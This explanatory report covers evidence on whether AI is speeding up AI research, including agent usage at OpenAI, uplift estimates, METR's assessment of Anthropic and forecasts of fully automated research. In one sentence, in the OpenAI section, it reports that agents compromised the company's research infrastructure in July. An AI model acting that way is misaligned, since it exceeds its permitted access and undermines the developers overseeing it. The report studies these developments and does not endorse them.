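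OpenAI has published the most detail about agents. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, agent time had been lower than human time. The top 10% of users each used more than $7,000 worth of AI a day, over ten times as much as the median researcher.

However, an hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents did. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown, so the increase wasn't due to agents alone.

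The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. It must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it could still be small. Over the same period, staff's use of agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) notes that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

### Tests of research skill

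A researcher's uplift depends on which parts of the job AI can do well, and companies have tried to measure this directly. OpenAI combines several tests based on real research tasks into an "RSI Index". GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent on it, against 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also published four separate scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in research systems | 50.0% | 68.3% |
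| Writing faster kernels | 29.3% | 61.1% |
| Improving a finished model through post-training | 38.8% | 50.3% |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 2.7% | 9.7% |

Sol's four scores average only 47 per cent, so the index must include other tests or weight them unequally. No people take part in the tests, so a gain of 16 points doesn't mean that researchers work 16 per cent faster. The low speedrun scores fit the evidence that agents are worse at improving training methods than at repairing or speeding up code. Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, beat Sol on the speedrun test with 14.5 per cent, so a single run of the index may not rank models reliably.

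Anthropic's comparison of research decisions tests judgement instead. Mythos Preview's suggestions won 64 per cent of the time where the researcher had gone off course, while models won only about 20 per cent of the time where the researcher had chosen well. If both rates apply to Mythos Preview, its suggestions would be better overall only if people went off course in more than two-thirds of their decisions:

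0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.50

Even so, a model like this could be a useful second opinion long before it was better than the researcher on average, if the researcher could tell when to rely on it.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

When AI speeds up some research tasks, AI progress as a whole speeds up by less, for two reasons. The first is Amdahl's law: the time spent on other tasks limits the overall speed-up. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The same work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of a week, a speed-up of about 1.8x. If coding had taken only a fifth of the week, the speed-up would be about 1.2x.

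The second loss occurs because research needs experiments as well as labour. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, uses a simple form of the production function for research effort:

speed of software progress = labour uplift^0.55 × growth in experiment compute^0.45

If compute stays the same, a 4x labour uplift makes software progress about 2.1x as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which AI labour doesn't speed up in this calculation. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75x as fast.

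| Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.75x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2x |
| 40x | 7.6x | 5.4x |

The weight of 0.55 is a guess. Greenblatt finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range a 4x labour uplift speeds up software progress by 1.5x to 2.6x. Ho and Whitfill's weight for compute leaves about a third for labour, which would give 1.6x. The formula is also unreliable for very large gains, since experiments might then hold research back much more.

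Anthropic is more pessimistic about how much higher productivity speeds up progress. It wrote of Mythos Preview that doubling the pace of progress this way would take a productivity uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what its staff had reported. In Greenblatt's formula, this implies a labour weight of about 0.25. Greenblatt doubts that 40x would achieve so little and suggests that Anthropic may not take its survey's numbers literally. Anthropic hasn't published the calculation, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

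The result also depends on what people mean by uplift. Greenblatt separates several meanings:

- Serial uplift of 4x is worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, but without AI.
- Parallel uplift of 4x is worth as much as having four times as many employees. This is less valuable, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.
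- A speed-up of 4x on current work means that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. This may be much less valuable, because people would have chosen other tasks.

The formula uses the serial figure. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agent time per human day is closer to a parallel one, and a typical survey answer may be closest to the speed-up on current work.

### Whether 4x is believable

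Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic had a serial uplift of 4x in spring 2026. That uplift would have raised overall progress to 1.75x its earlier pace, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration, and an effect that large should have been visible in the company's work. Anthropic reported that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. When it followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had competently carried out a plan written by a person.

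This isn't decisive, because Mythos Preview was new and its effect on later models had not yet appeared. Anthropic used that delay to argue that any acceleration before April was not evidence about Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thinks the opposite, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause an even larger one.

Greenblatt estimates, with low confidence, a speedup of about 1.55x for all work and 1.75x for research engineering, and believes well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. If the speedup had really been 4x, Greenblatt's median forecast for the time until coding is automated would have dropped from four years to about 1.3 years. Greenblatt asked companies to let outsiders collect better evidence, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later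 drew on non-public material from inside Anthropic.

### An estimate from code output

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reaches a higher figure from the eightfold rise in merged code. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with coding, and that people divide their time sensibly. In the simplest version:

uplift = (rise in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8x

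This is higher than the 1.8x in the example of Amdahl's law because researchers don't stick to their old mix of work. When code becomes cheap, they find ways to use more of it, such as running an extra analysis instead of arguing about whether they need one. How far they can do this depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between coding and other research work. Kwa found that it hardly affects the answer:

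| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, people spend less of their time coding once it becomes fast. Producing eight times as much code would then require an enormous speed-up per hour, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, people code nearly all day, so a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same output. The overall research speed-up is therefore almost the same in both cases.

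They cancel so closely by coincidence. Near σ = 1, the elasticity changes the uplift by an amount proportional to

(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M

where M is the rise in code output and ln is the natural logarithm. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that. At a rise of 3x or 30x, the assumed elasticity would matter much more.

The figure of 8 also rules out the strictest bottleneck, in which researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled their code output, because they would have had only twice as much time for the other work.

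Kwa's estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If that share was a third instead of a half, the uplift is 2x, and if it was a fifth, about 1.5x. Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median of what people said was reasonable.

Each line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than critical code, and adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Assuming a middle value of 1.83 means that Anthropic's real output rose only 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate drops to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent rise, because output per person went from 2.5x to 8x between late 2025 and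 mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

AI surely helps with some work besides coding. If it makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate rises to 3.2x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x and considers anything below 2x unlikely.

Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Nate Rush, who helped run the 2025 trial, argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x than 8x. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. Anthropic could narrow the gap between these estimates by checking how much of its merged code anyone uses and how its researchers divide their time.

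The disagreement affects how close the loop is to sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues used the staff's 4x without adjustment and estimated r × m × n at about 0.56, while a self-sustaining loop needs 1. With Kwa's 2.5x the product is about 0.37, and with Greenblatt's 1.55x it is about 0.18. Counting labour as only 0.55 of research effort would nearly halve each product, unless more efficient training also made experiments cheaper. All three uplift figures date from the first half of 2026, before the newer models that did much better in METR's pilot.

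## Whether company-wide progress has accelerated

A higher uplift matters to the loop only if the company's models then improve faster. In autumn 2026, METR looked for this speedup at Anthropic, using data the company normally keeps secret. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was by then causing most of the increase.

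### What METR had to work with

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also supplied measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

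METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models, according to Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

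### Turning benchmark scores into a pace

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's index gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and relates them with a formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Fitting these values to all the known scores puts models on one scale, even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

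Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and s is 0.1. A model's score should rise from 50 to 73 per cent as its capability increases from 150 to 160, but only from 95 to 98 per cent as its capability increases from 180 to 190. A few badly written questions could hide a difference that small. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to the maximum. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the AI R&D-relevant capabilities of public models are also getting harder to measure.

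METR compared how fast AECI rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it rose afterwards. An unreleased model has no launch date, so it is dated by the day most employees got access to it.

| Basis of the estimate | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4x |
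| METR's overall judgement | about 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

A 1.9x speedup means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The newer trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, a figure that the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) uses in *dprkay's Shortform*. Dividing that by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the older trend.

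The AECI scores that Anthropic published in December allow a crude check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025, a rise of about 15.5 points a year. At that pace, the score would have reached about 151 by the end of October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in November 2026, so the pace after October 2025 was about 28 points a year, or 1.8 times the old one. The estimate of the old pace relies on only two models, but the speedup calculated from released models alone is close to METR's figure.

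The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The wider range, from 1.1x to 2.9x, comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Gaining the last 5 percentage points on a benchmark takes a large increase in capability if a few of its tasks are extremely hard, but only a small one if its hardest tasks are slightly harder than the rest. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the scores about equally well, so the scores don't show which is right.

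METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. AECI may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would hide some of Anthropic's progress relative to theirs. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its own internal benchmarks. Tuning would distort the estimated acceleration only if the amount of tuning had changed over time, because a constant advantage raises the old and new scores equally.

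### A jump or a new trend

A single large improvement can look like a faster trend, depending on when it occurs. Mowshowitz says the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models are evidence against that explanation, because they continued to improve quickly after the jump. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9x.

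Progress could have both jumped and sped up. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and this also matched the points well. Starting the faster slope ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, raised that figure to 1.69. On this reading, progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached double the old pace only recently. The graph has too few points, with too much error in each, to distinguish this from METR's version.

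In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist accepts the faster trend but doubts that AI research assistants caused it. OpenAI's capability scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when coding agents were too weak to have been responsible. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, so each company's rate of improvement has doubled once. If the cause at OpenAI was large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later.

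In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI capability had accelerated. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted those three measures best. Reasoning models started with a jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration.

The OpenAI precedent is a serious objection, because OpenAI's pace stayed high for a long time without help from capable research agents. A doubled slope that lasts a year therefore does not by itself show that AI is doing research. METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed a lot to the fast progress of late 2025, but they disagree about what has kept progress fast since then.

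### What Anthropic removed

METR estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The figure applies to October 2026, so AI's share of all the extra progress since October 2025 was probably smaller. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

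Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions. METR was allowed to state those conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, who works at METR but hasn't seen the unredacted report, Anthropic also removed the reasons for believing that AI is the main cause.

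Readers can examine the AECI graph and argue about its slope, but the redactions mean they have to take the 80 per cent figure on trust. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate AI's share, and it saw far more of the evidence than its critics did. But it says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts with the same access might have chosen a different figure. The METR team was also not unanimous about the doubled pace.

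Anthropic said it wanted to avoid revealing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

Anthropic's earlier statements show how much can depend on unpublished figures. In August, its public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but smaller than 2x. According to Brinsa, a private version gave a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July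 models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works out how much more in three steps.

The first step separates software from training compute. AI doesn't make the chips arrive any faster, so better methods have to supply the whole increase:

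overall speed-up = software's share × software speed-up + compute's share × 1

For overall progress to double, software has to advance 2.5 times as fast if it normally supplies two-thirds of progress, or 3 times as fast if it supplies half. Cotra widens the range to between 2x and 3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra weights them equally, so research speed is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If compute stays the same, labour uplift has to be the square of the software speed-up, or between 4x and 9x.

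The third step accounts for research getting harder. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, while its human workforce grows at about the old rate, so AI has to help more every month to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months the necessary uplift might be about 10x, though it could be substantially more or less. This is serial uplift, equivalent to every researcher doing everything ten times as fast.

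Cotra's correction in the third step may be too small. Suppose software efficiency normally triples every year but has grown at 2.5 times that pace for six months. Software is then about 2.3 times as efficient as it would have been on the old trend. If the return to research, r, is 1, the company needs 2.3 times as much research effort to offset the extra difficulty. If all of that comes from labour, labour must rise by the square of 2.3, or about 5.2x. The required uplift is then 6.25 × 5.2, or about 32x. If r is 2, it is about 14x. Cotra's 10x fits a shorter acceleration, a higher return to research, or efficiency gains that also make experiments cheaper.

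Anthropic's staff reported a number close to Cotra's. Brinsa describes informal polls on the company's Slack in October, where staff reported an average speed-up of about 12x from Anthropic's best internal model. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. Earlier, in March, a more careful poll had found a median of 4x with Claude Mythos Preview.

The 10x and 12x figures probably measure different things, although Cotra finds the match striking. A person whose coding takes a twelfth of the time may answer "12x" even if thinking and meetings take as long as before. Staff also seem to have overestimated the March figure. Greenblatt puts the true uplift around then at about 1.55x, and Kwa puts it at about 2.5x. If people overestimated by the same proportion in October, 12x would correspond to a true uplift of about 5x to 7.5x. That would be enough for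 the first two steps of Cotra's calculation but probably not for the third.

### Whether research compute explains the difference

The economist Karthik Tadepalli replied to Cotra that growth in research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This could happen with the numbers in Cotra's calculation. Compute is tripling every year, according to Kwa. With equal weights for compute and labour, tripling experiment compute makes research √3, or 1.73, times as productive. Software progress needs to be 2.5 times as fast, so labour has to supply only the remaining factor of 1.44. That requires a labour uplift of about 2.1x, rather than the 6.25x needed without compute growth. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, compute supplies 60 per cent of the increase and labour 40 per cent. With Kwa's slightly lower compute weight of 0.45, the split is 54 to 46.

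An uplift of 2.1x is much easier to believe. It lies between Greenblatt's and Kwa's estimates for the first half of 2026 and does not depend on an unmeasured tenfold gain.

However, this calculation counts the whole tripling of compute as a cause of the acceleration. If Anthropic's research compute was also tripling every year before October 2025, that growth was already sustaining the old pace by offsetting the rising difficulty of research. Another year of the same growth would only keep progress steady, so compute would have to grow faster than before to contribute to an acceleration.

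For compute to explain half of a 2.5x software speed-up, it would have to contribute a factor of √2.5, or about 1.58. With equal weights, that requires 2.5 times as much research compute as the old trend would have provided, so research compute would have had to grow about 7.5-fold during the year instead of threefold. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, but that alone doesn't establish such a sharp rise. METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't rule it out, because a company can keep its training runs on trend while giving its researchers many more chips.

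The table applies Cotra's first two steps to different shares for AI, assuming that overall progress has doubled and that software normally supplies two-thirds of it.

| AI's share of the acceleration | Overall progress with AI's help alone | Software progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2x | 2.5x | 6.3x |
| 80% (METR's guess) | 1.8x | 2.2x | 4.8x |
| 40% | 1.4x | 1.6x | 2.6x |

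All three uplifts would be higher after the third step. The size of the acceleration matters as much as its cause. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4x is right, an AI uplift of 2.6x could account for all of the acceleration. If the acceleration was 3x, the uplift would have to be 16x. Figures for Anthropic's experiment compute before and after October 2025 would do the most to settle the disagreement between Cotra and Tadepalli.

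### Why a doubled pace may not compound

If Anthropic's pace rose from 15 AECI points a year to 29 and then stayed there, that was a one-time speed-up. METR's main analysis fits a straight line to the year after October 2025, so it gives the average pace for that year and can't show whether progress sped up during it. dprkay's sequence of 1.5x followed by 2x would suggest continuing acceleration, but it is one commenter's hypothesis about a handful of models.

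Anthropic also hired more researchers and bought more chips throughout the year, so even faster progress would not show that the software loop could continue without these additions. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring.

Cotra's third step suggests that AI may be providing more than a one-time gain. Discoveries are getting harder, so progress would slow again if the uplift from AI stopped growing. If Anthropic has held a doubled pace for many months, and AI is the main reason, then each new model has probably helped more than the last. That is feedback, but while staff and chips are also growing, feedback can be visible even if it is too weak to sustain itself.

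The staff polls give a rough estimate of the loop's strength. Between March and October, reported uplift tripled from 4x to 12x. At 29 points a year, AECI would have risen by about 17 points in those seven months, so uplift grew by about 7 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a self-sustaining loop needs about 15 per cent per point if r is 1. Even if staff reported their uplift correctly, the gain was less than half of what the loop would need. The two polls asked different questions, and a point on Anthropic's index may not exactly equal one on Epoch's, but these problems would have to be large to make up the difference.

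METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" in this area. Mowshowitz reads the report as finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI has published much about how its researchers work, but no estimate of how much faster its models are improving. In September 2026 it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers also needed less help from one another. Fewer people came to the sessions where several teams helped colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped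 holding them. Posts in a main channel for technical questions also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions moved.

These changes suggest that agents have removed some delays. But OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than its measures of code, experiments and agent use, because the least automated tasks will become the bottlenecks.

Security problems also affected OpenAI's pace of work that summer. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and the number of chips used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent in a week. About 85 per cent of the freed capacity went to other models. A company-wide rate of progress for those months would reflect these restrictions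 as well as any help from AI.

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it gives no rate for Google or any Chinese developer. Public benchmark scores can show whether a company's released models are improving faster, but the Anthropic case shows that including unreleased models can change the answer substantially.

### Whether discoveries are coming faster

If AI is speeding up research in general, discoveries outside the companies should be coming faster too. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tested this in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) by looking for a change of pace around January 2026 in public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. They counted discoveries regardless of who made them, so the totals include work by people who used AI without saying so.

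Security showed the clearest acceleration. The table shows the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker might exploit) in four sets of software. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is an encryption library.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown | Of these, credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
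| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

The total number of vulnerabilities somewhat overstates the change, because the most serious kinds generally increased less. In the first half of 2026, disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45 per cent from the previous six months, while those that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10 per cent. Attacks often come months after disclosure, so that gap may close.

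In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743 a month. Because a paper is not necessarily a discovery, Cunningham and Rush also looked at well-known lists of open problems. They found that AI had helped to solve three listed problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence became much stronger in November with an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which appears on several such lists.

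METR found no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress, which matters most to the research loop. It examined seven records of progress, including the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest in image recognition, the chess program Stockfish and software for solving optimisation problems. AI had contributed to some of them. A system from the company Hiverge cut the record in the image-recognition contest by about 23 per cent, but earlier advances had been as large. Stockfish kept improving at about 50 rating points a year, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6 per cent faster.

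One of the seven records, the matrix-multiplication exponent, has since fallen sharply. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. It had fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010, to about 2.371, and METR saw no sign of acceleration. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated method in October 2026 that lowered the exponent to 2.25, and a proof in November that no method can do better. The exponent describes growth for extremely large grids, so the result does not necessarily reduce the computation needed for training.

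The other algorithm records show no speed-up, which is hard to reconcile with a doubled pace at Anthropic. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on AI for finding security flaws than for improving algorithms, or that AI is better suited to some kinds of discovery than others. Poor records could also hide a change. Secrecy would explain the difference most directly, because an AI company has good reason to keep a better training method to itself. Outsiders may also lack the tools Anthropic has. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it limited how much the model would help with building frontier language models, including work on pretraining and AI chips.

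## What experts forecast and how their forecasts have fared

METR reported a doubled pace at Anthropic, which provides an early check on forecasts made before then. The few that can be checked were mostly too cautious. Most forecasts of full automation are for 2027 and 2028, so nobody can check them yet.

### METR's pilot survey

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI progress, and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in general forecasting contests (METR, 2025). They asked how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster gave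 it 8 per cent.

A threefold acceleration would require very large gains because growth compounds. If physical compute grew 4x a year and training efficiency 3x, effective compute grew 12x a year, or about three million-fold in six years. Achieving the same increase in two years would require growth of 12³, or about 1,700x a year. If physical compute kept growing at 4x a year, efficiency would have to grow about 430x a year, which is five and a half times its old pace on a logarithmic scale.

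The question does not require AI to be the cause, so a sudden build-up of chips would count. Both groups thought such a build-up unlikely and considered post-training the part most likely to speed up. The answer will also be hard to establish. METR defined effective compute by how much more compute the developers of an older model would have needed to match a newer one, given about three months to adapt their methods. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge whether the two models match in economic value.

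Participants then forecast again, supposing that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5 per cent. A test of month-long research would therefore resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration, but AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would resolve little of it, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

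There were eight experts, so replacing one or two could have moved their median substantially. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, and the written reasons suggest that some participants understood the definitions differently. The outcome will also be weak evidence of which group forecasts better. It will favour the experts' 20% forecast over the superforecasters' 8% by 2.5 to 1 if the acceleration happens, and the superforecasters by only 92 to 80 if it doesn't.

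Anthropic's doubled pace falls short of the survey's threshold, and it has lasted about a year at one company. But METR measured it against 2024 and 2025, when frontier capability scores were already rising almost twice as fast as before. A developer that sped up both times would be improving at nearly four times its original pace, though Anthropic's scores sped up only once. Whether the industry meets the threshold could therefore depend on the baseline used.

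### Interviews with researchers

The survey included few people who build frontier models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on 40- to 60-minute interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

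Seventeen of them described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs the whole cycle. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

The company researchers mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements. The academics were more divided, and more of them expected major obstacles that would require new concepts. One doctoral student argued that language models can't produce ideas that change the field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, which could become an enormous search through possible training settings.

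Compute came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad.

Participants also offered explanations for the divide. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections to AI progress fail one after another, and that their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. An academic said raising the subject at a university could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to leave a university for an AI company, and the companies need to impress investors. Company staff therefore have better information than academics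 and a stronger reason to be optimistic.

The interviews are useful for the reasons people gave, but they can't show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who accepted came through personal contacts and recommendations. A single author grouped the answers into themes, and Claude sorted the transcripts into the categories used in the charts.

One prediction from the interviews has been partly tested. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and a fifth expected companies to release them. Anthropic has done some of both, selling very capable models while using stronger ones internally for months.

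### Dates from the companies

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a chance of at least 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement (*Import AI 455*, 2026). He put the chance at 30 per cent for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the forecast as the chance of a model "fully training its successor". That is a stricter test than Clark's opening definition, which requires only that a system could plausibly build its successor.

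Clark argues that AI research is mostly methodical engineering, in which researchers enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it. AI has become good at the parts of this work that benchmarks cover. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can improve small models through further training, the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions that human researchers had trained.

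The 2027 figure is lower because Clark thinks research also needs some unorthodox ideas, which AI had not yet produced in a major way. If the forecast fails, Clark would conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix. Clark has an interest in Anthropic's success but relied mainly on public evidence, so outsiders can check the argument. Ryan Greenblatt used much of the same evidence but was far less confident. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent.

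OpenAI has set target dates rather than estimating a probability. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first deadline. The company set the goal, defined "intern" and judged the result using its own measurements. The definition covers only well-defined tasks under human direction, so meeting it is little evidence of whether research as a whole is faster.

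OpenAI describes the 2028 system as a researcher that works under human supervision, so the company could meet its second deadline without satisfying Clark's definition. It could also miss the deadline by choice, since it has promised to slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough.

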